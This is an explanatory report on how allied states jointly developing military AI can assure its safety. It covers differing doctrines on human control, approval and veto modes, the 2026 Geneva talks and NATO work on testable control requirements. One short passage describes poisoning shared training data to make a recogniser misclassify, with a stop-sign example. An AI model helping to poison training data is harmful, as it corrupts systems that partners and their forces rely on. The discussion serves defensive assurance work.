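# Safety assurance for military AI built jointly by countries with different doctrines

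## Why joint development makes military AI harder to assure

Military AI is software that does work once done by human operators, such as recognising targets, steering uncrewed vehicles or sorting surveillance images. Groups of countries now develop some of it together. Each country must then satisfy itself that the product is safe to use, following its own laws, chain of command and rules on when a machine may fire.

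The first signature project of AUKUS Pillar II, the technology arm of the pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, is a set of payloads and supporting systems for uncrewed undersea vehicles, with delivery from 2027, according to the UK government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026). Under the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a fighter that will offer its pilots AI support and direct drones in flight, as West (2026) reported in *Edgewing opens first GCAP engineering site in Turin*. The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) of France, Germany and Spain lost its common fighter in June 2026, but Janes reported that joint work on its drones and "air combat cloud" would continue.

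### What counts as co-development

Co-development means that two or more states jointly set the requirements for a system and design it, sharing the cost and the work. In co-production, two or more states manufacture a system whose design may belong to only one of them. Official labels do not always distinguish the two. The US procurement rule *225.871-2 Definitions* uses "cooperative project" for jointly managed arrangements under a written agreement, including shared research, joint production and the purchase of another NATO member's equipment. Identifying a co-development project therefore requires checking who wrote the requirements.

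Partners in the same program can have different roles. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) on armaments cooperation uses the F-35 fighter as an example. Britain was a full co-developer, having joined in 1995 under a memorandum that gave it a part in setting requirements and in design. After system development began in 2001, the United States invited seven more countries to help pay for the program and offered them access to the aircraft, some say in management and a share of the manufacturing. Their role was somewhere between co-developer and co-producer.

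Countries that develop a system together commit their money before there is a design to inspect, and have to agree among themselves what the tests should show. A foreign buyer of a major US system normally sees a finished design with a test record, and can ask for more evidence or walk away. The United States will generally sell such a system abroad only after it has completed operational testing and been approved for full-rate production, according to the Defense Security Cooperation University's textbook *Systems Acquisition and International Armaments Cooperation* (2024). An earlier sale needs a waiver, and the contract must warn the customer that the United States may never put the system into production.

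When countries develop a military AI system together, each government has to vouch for it. When allies only fight side by side, each brings equipment that its own authorities have approved. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin-Greenberg, 2020) notes that the US-led coalition in Iraq in 2003 had more than three dozen members. In such a coalition, one ally's badly tested drone may well endanger another's ship, but the ship's government never vouched for the drone.

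### Who accepts the risk

Doctrine is a military's guidance on how its forces fight, including who may authorise force. Its command structure determines who gives orders to whom, and therefore which officer could approve or forbid a particular shot. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Engineers usually present that evidence in an assurance case, which is a written argument that the system is acceptable for a stated use in stated conditions. For example, they might argue that a ship's gun cannot fire into the ship's own mast because a mechanical stop limits its arc, and cite inspectors' tests of the stop at every bearing.

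No safety argument removes all risk, so someone has to read it and decide whether the force will accept the risk that remains. Within one country, that person belongs to a single chain of authority headed by a minister. For programme decisions in general, an American programme manager reports to a programme executive officer, who answers to the acquisition chief of a military service. According to DSCU, the costliest programmes come under an Under Secretary of Defense. Countries differ in who signs off on safety, but two American engineers who disagree over whether a missile is safe enough can always take the dispute up the chain to someone with the authority to settle it.

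A partnership has no single authority that can accept a weapon's risks on behalf of every member and answer for that decision. Its members can set up a joint office with a budget, a schedule and a test programme, and the office can assemble one body of evidence for all of them. But it cannot order a member's navy to operate a weapon that the member's own government thinks unsafe, and it does not answer to that member's parliament or courts afterwards. The founding agreements tend to deal with other matters. According to DSCU, participants must agree on how to perform the work, how to share the costs and what rights each will have in the results.

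Countries that develop a weapon jointly can divide its costs but not its risks. The United States and Australia have jointly developed the Mark 48 torpedo since 2003, and under the agreement that ran from 2009 to 2019 they split an estimated $407 million 85:15, according to the Congressional Research Service. An Australian submarine bears the full hazard of the torpedoes on board regardless of Australia's share of the cost, and American approval of that risk cannot replace Australia's own.

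### Three navies and one interceptor

Suppose states A, B and C jointly build a ship-defence system that recognises incoming drones and can fire interceptors at them. State A always requires approval mode, in which the system may engage a target only after a person approves. State B allows veto mode, in which the system engages unless a person stops it in time. State C allows veto mode only against uncrewed targets and requires approval mode for anything that might have people aboard.

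Suppose twelve drones approach a ship together at 50 metres per second, and the system recognises them 3 kilometres away. They will arrive in 60 seconds. If the operator needs 10 seconds to judge each one, and we ignore the interceptor's flight time, the operator can judge only six. These numbers are made up, but the same problem arises in any attack that arrives faster than the operator can judge the targets. On A's ship, the system holds fire on the other six, and they reach the ship. On B's ship, the system fires at the other six although nobody has looked at them, and if one is actually a rescue helicopter that strayed into the area, its crew may die.

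Although the software, sensors and operator are the same in both cases, A's assurance case has to show that a person can keep up, while B's has to show that the recogniser seldom mistakes something else for a drone. Evidence that satisfies A may therefore be of almost no use to B.

Under C's rule, the system must classify a target as crewed or uncrewed before it can select the mode that applies. If it mislabels a crewed light aircraft as a drone, it also removes the requirement for human approval in the case where C most wants it. For A and B, that label never changes what the operator has to do. C will therefore want this error measured separately, in its own waters and against the aircraft that fly there, early enough to affect the design.

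### Why learned software adds to the difficulty

Partners in older projects also disagreed about requirements, but once they agreed on one they could usually write it down, for example that a fuse must not arm within a set number of metres of the barrel. Nobody can write a comparable description of what a drone looks like to a camera at dusk, half hidden by spray. Developers instead collect labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts the software until it sorts them correctly. The examples in effect serve as the specification, so whoever supplies them strongly influences what the system does.

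Agreeing on the general terms in a requirements document may not help much. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for military systems to be "secure and reliable" but, as the German Marshall Fund's *From Divergence to Cooperation* pointed out, does not define the terms. Two partners could accept that phrase but have different error rates in mind.

Test results for AI apply to a narrower range of conditions than those for ordinary software. Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explained that current methods check a system, especially one built with deep learning, only for the context in which it is tested. Good results there do not ensure good results elsewhere. This matters for a partnership because its members sail in different places. If A supplied most of the images, from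 a cold northern sea, a high test score may be a poor guide to performance in a hazy strait off B's coast full of fishing boats and hobby drones. Three navies have a broader range of operating conditions than one, meaning the places, weather, targets, traffic and enemy action for which partners have designed and tested a system, and each partner holds evidence about its own part of that range.

Countries that build a system together will not share all the evidence needed to assure it. In *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II*, a 2026 commentary for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Gerald Mako noted that much of the sensor data for undersea systems may be classified, incomplete or unevenly shared, which can make systems behave differently under the same conditions. Mako also warned that partners may update AI components faster than their validation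 methods can follow, and that the three AUKUS countries already take different approaches to software assurance. The commentary reports no trial or incident that shows how large these effects are, so it is best read as an informed warning.

Updates can cause problems even when the partners share their data. If B hands over its images of the strait and the developers retrain the recogniser on them, it gets better in B's waters but may get slightly worse in A's, because retraining can also change how it handles cases very different from those that prompted the update. A must then repeat tests because of a change it didn't request. If A declines the update, the partners have to maintain two versions of the shared system and two sets of evidence.

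Pooling data also gives an enemy more ways to attack. An attacker can "poison" a training set by adding false or altered examples. Lin-Greenberg cited an experiment in which researchers used this method to make a program mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. Some allies protect their networks less well than others, so an attacker will look for the weakest one, and the damage then spreads to every partner that trains on the shared data.

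### Lin-Greenberg on alliances and AI

In 2020 Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist then at the University of Pennsylvania, described many of these problems as a matter of alliance politics. Lin-Greenberg argued that AI worsens the long-standing difficulty of getting allied forces to work together and allied governments to reach decisions.

Some allies will have military AI and others will not, so the better equipped end up carrying more of the load and resenting it. Something similar happened over Kosovo in 1999, when many NATO members had few precision-guided weapons and often lacked the training to use them. Sharing data is also difficult. Governments are used to giving allies finished intelligence reports with the technical details of the source removed. Training an AI system may require raw files in far larger quantities, and those can expose what a country's sensors can and cannot detect.

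The second difficulty is mostly that allies may have less time to agree on a response. Before 1978, NATO analysts thought that the Warsaw Pact would need 30 days to prepare an attack, which left the allies a week to choose a response. Soviet modernisation cut the preparation time to 14 days and the allies' decision time to four. Lin-Greenberg expected AI to shorten these periods further for both sides, while allies would still have to consult one another. Uneven trust in AI among allies would make the problem worse. In a 2018 survey, 13 per cent of respondents in Japan said they trusted AI, compared with 25 per cent in the United States and 43 per cent in Turkey. The argument about trust is weaker, because these figures describe the public's view of AI in general, and an officer who has read the test record of a particular interceptor may think differently.

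Lin-Greenberg's remedies include formal agreements on where allies will use AI and common data formats set through NATO standardisation agreements (STANAGs), which members choose whether to ratify and implement. They also include secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method that lets several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to each other. To address the shortage of time, Lin-Greenberg recommends giving commanders authority in advance, as NATO did after the 1970s and considered doing again for missile defence, but concedes that junior commanders might then use force in ways their governments did not want.

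Advance authority would suit B, whose captain could receive permission before sailing to leave the system in veto mode. It would not help A, whose rule requires the captain to approve each target, however early the captain receives permission to do so. Advance authority works for allies who agree on the principle and lack only the time to confer, but partners with different doctrines disagree on the principle itself, and they will find this out while writing the requirements, long before any crisis. Lin-Greenberg wrote mainly about allied operations and offered the article as a framework for later testing, so it leaves most questions about the design stage unanswered.

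### The CSET toolbox

In a paper published a year later, Stanley-Lockman comes closer to addressing the design stage. Stanley-Lockman warns that if countries build AI decision aids on different doctrinal, legal and policy assumptions, coalitions risk fielding systems that partners cannot use. The paper proposes that the US Department of Defense use its existing cooperation agreements for AI, since new ones take years to negotiate.

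Test and evaluation agreements are the most relevant of these tools. The United States had separate agreements with eleven countries, including Australia, France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. They let one country use another's test facilities for a fee, post staff there and spread tests over several years, which matters for software that needs retesting after each change. Stanley-Lockman also saw a political gain, because a system that performs predictably on an unfamiliar foreign range gives the host a reason to trust it that an American test report would not. Defence procurement agreements allow annexes that list exactly which technical data may cross the border, and they could also fund joint research on training methods that keep sensitive data at home.

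According to the paper, Japan, South Korea and India had no test agreement of this kind, partners may hold back test results that reveal weaknesses in their own systems, and contractors often own the data that governments would like to exchange. One of the privacy-preserving methods, federated learning, trains a model on each partner's own machines so that the data never moves, but in 2021 it was estimated to need about ten times as much computing as ordinary training.

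These tools would help A, B and C a good deal in establishing facts. They could use a shared range to measure how often the recogniser mistakes a helicopter for a drone in a given sea state. But each government would still decide for itself whether that rate is low enough for veto mode, and the tools provide no way to handle disagreements between governments.

The agreements have also become harder to obtain. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, reports in *International Agreements* (2026) that new and amended acquisition arrangements with foreign partners fell from 73 in fiscal year 2022 to 58 in 2025. Their combined value dropped by 87 per cent between 2021 and 2025. Officials blamed staff shortages, a stricter reading of the rules on equal cost sharing, and reviews that typically take 3 to 15 months against a general goal of 90 days. The department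 also now wants six months' notice of any substantive amendment, such as a change of scope, up from 60 days. GAO's count covers every kind of military equipment, so it does not show that AI projects in particular have suffered.

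## What governments mean by human control

The three navies in the ship-defence example each had an exact rule about when the system may fire. Real governments seldom publish such exact rules. They publish phrases such as "meaningful human control" and put the detail in rules of engagement, the mostly secret orders that tell forces when they may shoot. Countries planning a joint weapon therefore have to find out which systems each government would permit, whether or not their published phrases match.

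Governments have argued over the wording on human control mainly in Geneva, at meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The CCW is part of international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how wars may be fought. It requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and take precautions. Even Russia, which opposes new rules, accepts that IHL applies in full to weapons that use AI. Governments disagree about what a person must do to comply with IHL when software picks the target.

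### Four phrases for the human role

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, and no treaty has defined it. People who use the phrase usually want someone who understands the target and its surroundings to decide on each attack and to answer for the result. Bangladesh's delegate took this position in September 2026 at the Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW body that drafted text on autonomous weapons. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the delegate warning against human involvement becoming "merely remote or procedural", though the transcript is machine-made and its wording may be slightly off.

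On this reading, veto mode is acceptable only if the operator can judge when to use the veto. For six of the twelve drones in the earlier example, the operator could press the stop button but had no way of knowing whether to.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for IHL, takes a less strict position in one respect. Its delegate told the same meeting that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in each specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. An officer could exercise much of the required control before launch by choosing a small area, a short period and a type of target that no civilian object resembles. Veto mode can meet this requirement even when the operator is too slow to veto an attack, provided those limits are tight enough.

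The United States requires a weapon's design to leave its commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. American officials have explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the mission. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding to switch a weapon on in a given place against a given kind of threat, without anyone having to look at each target.

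The directive therefore permits veto mode. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even when an operator is watching and can override it. Senior officials must review most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon exempts some supervised weapons from that review, including those that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, if the targets are objects, not people. State B's system would probably qualify. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

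The Pentagon can rewrite this directive without consulting anyone abroad, so partners should name the edition they rely on and check it again before fielding a system. American organisation in this field is also changing quickly. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026.

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* uses the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" for weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry explained that this could mean real-time supervision or limits that people set in advance. Veto mode is clearly allowed. A weapon that nobody watches after launch might also be allowed if the limits are good enough for the setting. The British phrase is close in effect to the American one, but "involvement" is weaker than "judgment"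 and could cover a person who only programmed the search area.

The UN talks produced a fourth phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the December version of the expert group's working draft, applied the phrase to a whole chain of command and did not assign the decision to any one person. States were to have a human assess the legal obligations. They were also to restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and to stop the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention. Finally, they were to ensure that someone could deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it could destroy or disable itself. A weapon in veto mode would easily comply, and because of the "and/or", so could a weapon with a reliable self-destruct timer that nobody could call back.

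Human Rights Watch (2025) objected to "context-appropriate", citing experience with cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. Defenders of these weapons often said they would be safe against tanks in a desert, but states that owned them then used them repeatedly in towns. The organisation argued that the amount of human control available should determine which contexts are acceptable, and that the draft reversed this. The objection is especially strong for a joint system. If A and B both accept "context-appropriate" control, B may think a strait full of fishing boats is a fit context for veto mode while A does not, and neither can use the agreed phrase to show that the other is wrong.

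### Positions within each programme

The three AUKUS governments hold similar positions. In 2023 Australia, Britain and the United States, along with Japan and three other countries, submitted draft articles on autonomous weapons to the expert group. The articles were based on existing IHL. They would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with it and set measures for the rest. In a 2019 paper, Australia described its own approach as a "system of control" spread over design, testing, legal review, training, rules of engagement and the order to attack, so that control does not depend on any one stage. This approach is compatible with the American idea of judgment and the British idea of involvement, and all three allow veto mode.

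The AUKUS partners could thus probably agree on a sentence about human control within a week. But the 2023 articles set no numerical limits on how long a weapon may search or how large an area it may cover. Such limits are important for undersea vehicles, because radio hardly penetrates seawater and a submerged vehicle may be out of contact for long periods. Approval mode and veto mode both require a link to a person. If the partners ever arm such a vehicle, control will consist almost entirely of limits set beforehand, which they will have to agree on.

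The GCAP partners, Britain, Italy and Japan, differ more. Japan told the United Nations in a 2024 working paper that it had no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate without human involvement. It left open the option of developing weapons that have autonomous functions but keep humans involved, which it expected to reduce human error and save labour. Its defence ministry has since created a review procedure for AI equipment based on this position. Italy wants a treaty more than the other two do. In 2023 it joined France, Germany and others in proposing a "two-tier" approach, under which states would outlaw some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

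Italy takes a broad view of human control. In September 2026, at the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate welcomed the idea that people exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly". A drone flying with the new fighter might lose its radio link after the pilot has approved an attack on a particular kind of radar. Britain's policy allows limits set in advance to count as human involvement, and Italy's "indirectly" seems to as well. Japan would have to decide whether the pilot's approval counts as human involvement in the attack or only in the launch, because its general statement can support either answer.

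France, Germany and Spain, the partners in what remains of FCAS, have the most similar diplomatic positions. France distinguishes two classes of weapon, following a 2021 opinion from its defence ministry's ethics committee. It has renounced fully autonomous lethal weapons, which could change their own rules of operation, including those on engaging targets, and act without any assessment of the situation by human command. It permits, under conditions, partially autonomous weapons, which may identify, classify and engage targets by themselves, but only within a framework that commanders set and control.

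The French distinction depends largely on whether the software can alter its instructions, and not at all on whether a person approves each shot. Engineers can inspect that more easily than they can inspect an operator's state of mind. State B's system, in veto mode, is permitted if the captain has set the area and the kind of target. The same system would be forbidden if it could widen its own target list during a battle, even with an operator at the stop button.

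Germany's 2021 coalition government rejected lethal autonomous weapons that people have no control over. In 2022 Germany and Spain joined France and four other European states in a paper that applied the two-tier idea. States would outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and would regulate others. Germany, Spain and France therefore all leave room for veto mode. The word "completely" makes the ban narrow, since hardly any weapon that a military would want to buy operates completely outside its chain of command.

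### From the July draft to the September report

The expert group finished three years of work early on 5 September 2026. The Dutch chair had circulated a draft report in July, and delegations changed it substantially in the final week. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) described the July draft paragraph by paragraph, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) listed what the adopted report left out.

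| Subject | July draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", exercised directly or indirectly |
| Law that users must obey | International law generally | International law applicable in armed conflict, according to the chair; IHL only, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Qualities of the system | Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | None of the four terms; people must be able to understand its use and expected effects |
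| Design and development | Mentioned | Not mentioned |

Delegates disagreed over the change in word order. Israel's delegate said that treating "human judgment and control" as a single concept suggests that someone keeps control while the weapon operates. With the order reversed, "human" applies only to judgment, so control can come from something other than a person. The British delegate made this argument explicitly, telling the expert group that human mechanisms are only one part of a broader set of controls. Portugal had argued that control must be inherently human. Greece accepted the new order because the draft still explained that humans exercise the control.

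Suppose engineers program a drone so that it cannot leave a 5-kilometre box. Britain would count the box as a control measure, with a person judging whether this box, on this day, will keep the attack lawful. Portugal would consider the box a feature of the machine and still require someone to be in control of the drone. The adopted wording is closer to Britain's view. Türkiye said for the record that it does not read the text as requiring constant direct human control, according to a United Nations transcript of 4 September.

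The deletions in the table's third row matter more for safety assurance. The July draft had asked that a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions be adequately predictable and reliable, which partners could test on a range. On 3 September the chair still hoped to keep the disputed terms by explaining them, but acknowledged, according to that day's United Nations transcript, that some delegations did not regard them as agreed terms in international humanitarian law. The final report requires only that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances, so an unreliable weapon could meet the requirement if its manual explained it well.

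France afterwards named several subjects on which the experts had failed to agree: the review of modified systems, limits on a system's changes to its own mission parameters, the technical features of testing and evaluation, and accountability in practice. The American delegate also said the group had needed more time on when and how states should review modifications. Joint developers most need a common position on these subjects. France's own distinction between forbidden and permitted weapons also depends on the limits on a system's changes to its mission parameters.

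The report provisionally defines the lethal autonomous weapons under discussion as those that can identify, select and engage a target without referring the matter to a human. The chair recorded that neither the designers' purpose nor the weapon's primary function affects whether it meets this definition. The chair also distinguished between a specific group of targets that personnel have selected, such as a particular formation, and a category from which the system selects targets.

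On the ship, if an officer marks the twelve approaching drones on a screen and orders the system to shoot them down, that use appears to fall outside the description because people have chosen the group. It falls inside if the officer authorises fire at any small drone within 3 kilometres, because the system then chooses the targets. However, A, B and C buy the same software, which can run in veto mode on all their ships. If systems are classified by capability, A's copy may be a lethal autonomous weapon even though A's rules always require approval, unless veto mode is removed from A's version and not just switched off.

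### The November Review Conference

The experts' report went to the CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. A majority wanted to start negotiating. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) had counted 76 states, 70 of them CCW parties, in favour of negotiations based on the experts' text as it stood before the September cuts. In October an Irish-led coalition of 50 states had asked for 25 days of negotiation in 2027, leading to a draft protocol that year. Britain did not join the coalition, which included Italy, France and Germany according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting.

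Russia held up the agenda on the first day, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the draft changed over the final days. It began as a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon it referred to a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. Overnight this became an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions, which was presumed to be a protocol until that presumption was also dropped. At about 2:00 a.m. the draft still called for states to negotiate an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and by 3:30 it had been replaced with "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

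The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but did not decide whether it will be binding. An expert group will report in 2028, and any of the 128 parties can still block a rule after that. AUKUS partners expect to start receiving their undersea payloads in 2027, so they cannot wait for the Geneva talks to produce a rule.

Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, Britain and Japan were among the states resisting binding rules, as Stanciuc reported. France called for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany for an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. These accounts are anonymous and second-hand, but they fit what the same governments said in public. In September Japan had asked for further discussion towards rules that could command consensus, while France had said the next mandate could be for negotiation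 and that it would be flexible. Neither account places Australia or Spain on either side. Spain is not on the published list of the 50, but that list was partial, so Spain may still have been among them.

The diplomatic split therefore divides the GCAP partners, with Italy on one side and Britain and Japan on the other. France and Germany both supported negotiations, though by the end they insisted less on legal force. The reports describe the positions of two AUKUS governments, both of which opposed binding rules. None of the partners was among the seven countries that led the push for a treaty within a year, which Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) lists as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

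### A binding rule or national policy

A binding common rule would give joint developers one requirement to design to. Austria's delegate argued in September that states need legal clarity to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Each additional national rule may also give engineers another mode to build and assure. A treaty would also outlast governments, which matters because a fighter may stay in service for decades.

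Voluntary commitments can lose support quickly, as the recent American record shows. In 2023 the United States launched the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which all eight partner governments endorsed. It calls for rigorous testing within well-defined uses and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but does not prescribe any level of human control over an attack. In 2024 the United States was among more than 60 countries that signed a "blueprint" at the Seoul summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed its declaration. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* reports that the United States did not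 sign, although Germany, France and Britain did.

US voting at the United Nations changed in the same way. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reported that the United States supported a resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one a year later, arguing that the second risked leading to a global governance regime. None of this changed what any weapon was allowed to do, but it suggests that a partner should not build a long programme on the assumption that another partner's declared principles will stay the same.

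A treaty could also add rules that IHL lacks. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat where they would pose no risk of hitting civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also wants to limit the targets of other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries troops in the morning but not by the afternoon, and software may not detect the change. Partners could turn both rules into design requirements fairly directly.

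Opponents reply, with some reason, that any rule broad enough to win consensus will be too vague to help. The ICRC noted that the measures in the experts' draft set no maximum area or duration. "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" would mean the same in a treaty as in a policy paper, so A and B could both ratify it and still disagree about the strait. The ICRC's two additions are specific enough to avoid this objection, but neither would settle the dispute over the ship, because the attacking drones are military by nature and have no one aboard.

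The case for relying on existing law and national policy rests on the variety of situations in which forces fight. Singapore's delegate objected to an Irish proposal that people keep the capacity to give effect to their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. The delegate said that air-defence threats may arrive within seconds and leave no time for a meaningful intervention. In the ship example, a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the 3 kilometres of warning in 10 seconds, which is as long as the operator needs to judge one target. A treaty that demanded a real veto in every case would either leave the ship without a usable defence or make its crew pretend to exercise that veto.

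The example shows that a rule needs an exception for close defence against missiles, but it doesn't show that states should have no common rule. The Pentagon's exemption for defending ships and bases suggests that officials can write such an exception fairly easily.

Governments also worry about enemies who would ignore the rules. BTW Media reported that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called this a "prisoner's dilemma", because countries that favour responsible AI fear losing ground to rivals that do not. This is a serious objection to a treaty that Russia stays out of, but a weaker one to a rule among partners, who can write it into their own programme agreement without asking Russia or persuading 128 states. The partners would still give up whatever military advantage the forbidden weapon offered. If they forbade only weapons that one of them had already renounced, as France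 has renounced weapons that rewrite their own target lists, that partner would give up nothing more, and the others would learn early whether they were willing to match it.

On balance, the argument over a treaty matters less to joint developers than the diplomatic effort suggests. Existing law already binds all of them but does not specify which mode to build, and the instruments proposed in Geneva would not have specified it either.

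### Differences over words and differences over weapons

Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) argued that treating the choice as one between a ban and nothing may hide points on which states already agree. Partners could check for such agreement by asking each government about particular weapons rather than about phrases like "human control".

None of the eight governments' general positions prohibits veto mode for defending a ship against missiles and drones. The American, British, Australian and Japanese navies have for years carried Phalanx, a gun that can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles automatically. State A's blanket requirement for approval is therefore stricter than any partner's declared policy, although a real government may well impose it for a particular mission through its rules of engagement. In this case, the disagreement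 over "judgment", "involvement" and "control" is mostly about wording.

The partners agree less about weapons that operate away from a ship. Suppose a drone with no radio link searches a stretch of coast for a class of vehicle. The United States could approve it after senior review, and Britain could approve it if the limits suited the context. France would ask whether commanders had fixed the framework and whether the drone could alter that framework. Japan, Germany, Spain and Italy would each have to decide whether limits set before launch are enough human involvement or control, and their published phrases do not commit them to an answer. Two partners could both use the term "context-appropriate" and still disagree about whether the drone is acceptable.

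Partner countries may also differ over weapons that attack people. The Pentagon's directive exempts defensive systems from full senior review only if they target objects. It requires that review for autonomous weapons aimed at people but does not ban them. The experts' text does not include the ICRC's proposed ban on such weapons. A programme whose system is intended only for use against drones and missiles can avoid this dispute by writing that restriction into the requirements. If one partner later wants to add people to the target list, the others can cite the agreed requirement when they object.

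## Turning human control into a testable requirement

If partners restrict a weapon's targets to drones and missiles, testers can fly a crewed aircraft past it and see whether it holds fire. They cannot test in this way whether a weapon allows "appropriate human judgment", because they cannot tell from the phrase what to look for. Partners have to break it down into things they can count, time or observe, and then agree on a value for each.

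### The parts of control

The limits on targets, area, duration and number of engagements in the UN experts' 2025 draft restrict what a weapon can do while nobody intervenes. Other requirements are meant to give the person supervising it the necessary information, enough time to use it and a way to stop the weapon. Partners also have to agree on what the system does if it receives no answer, whether because the operator hasn't responded or because the link has failed. That behavior may be the only difference between approval mode and veto mode, which can have identical screens and buttons.

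The table shows how A, B and C might write such requirements for their ship-defence system. The values are made up.

| Part of control | Possible requirement | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | Missiles and uncrewed aircraft only | Fly crewed aircraft past the sensors and count how often the system selects one |
| Area | Within 3 kilometres of the ship | Fly targets along both sides of the boundary |
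| Duration | Stops after 30 minutes unless an officer renews the order | Leave it running without renewal |
| Number of engagements | Four per order | Present a fifth target |
| Information shown | Image, track and all known traffic near the target | Pause a simulated attack and ask operators what is near the target |
| Time to decide | 12 seconds for each target | Time operators in simulated attacks |
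| Ability to stop | A stop order takes effect within 1 second, until launch | Give stop orders at random moments |
| Silent operator | Approval mode: hold fire. Veto mode: fire at the last useful moment | Tell the operator to do nothing |
| Failed link | Hold fire after 2 seconds without a signal | Cut the link at each stage of an engagement |

Some of these values depend on one another. A drone flying at 50 metres per second covers a kilometre in 20 seconds, so a partner that wants to give operators 20 more seconds can ask for sensors that recognise drones a kilometre farther out. If no affordable sensor can do that, the partner has to accept quicker checks, more operators or a system that handles fewer targets.

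### NATO's HFM-330 research group

NATO researchers have drafted requirements of this kind. A group named HFM-330, after the alliance's Human Factors and Medicine panel, studied human control of AI systems for four years. Boardman and McNeish describe its work in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* and thank members from Australia, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States. The countries they list include at least one from each of AUKUS, GCAP and FCAS, but not Italy, Japan or Spain.

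In the group's working description, people have control if they can make informed choices in time to influence a system, either to produce an effect they want or to prevent one they don't. An earlier NATO team had divided control into six dimensions, each a matter of degree:

- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action
- ability to change the system's behaviour, during use or through limits set beforehand
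- time to decide and act
- understanding of the situation
- understanding of the system's state and of the reasons for its advice
- ability to predict what the system will do

HFM-330 wrote at least one sample requirement for each dimension. The one on time requires a system to provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation and the system's state, predict its behaviour, and make and carry out a decision. The square brackets mark a value that each project has to fill in, together with a test. Boardman and McNeish define a requirement as an unambiguous statement that someone can test or measure, so the samples are only templates.

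That is reasonable for a national project, because the right number of seconds depends on the weapon. In a joint project, A and B disagree about what belongs in the brackets, and both could sign the template without settling anything. "[Sufficient freedom of choice]" is also much harder to fill in than a time in seconds, because it has no obvious unit. Partners might instead list the options that the operator must have, such as delaying an engagement or calling up another sensor, in addition to approving or rejecting the target.

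The group's second contribution was to describe a system's life cycle. Law, policy and doctrine shape the design, and the system then goes through testing, training and mission planning, use and debriefing. What people learn at the end feeds back into the earlier stages. A value measured at one stage can become invalid at another. Suppose testers find that operators need 12 seconds to check a target. If those operators trained for two months and B's sailors train for two weeks, the figure may not hold on B's ships. Retraining the recogniser can also invalidate the figure, since operators may no longer predict correctly where the software goes wrong.

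Boardman and McNeish add that people can control each system separately and still lose control of several connected ones. An officer who can supervise one ship's launcher may not cope with alerts from three. They also accept that limits set beforehand are sometimes the only option. They warn against "nominal human control", where a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy and has no real influence. The summary of the NATO symposium where they presented this work called for more research on robust measures of human control, so the templates are only a starting point.

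### Two drones in 20 seconds

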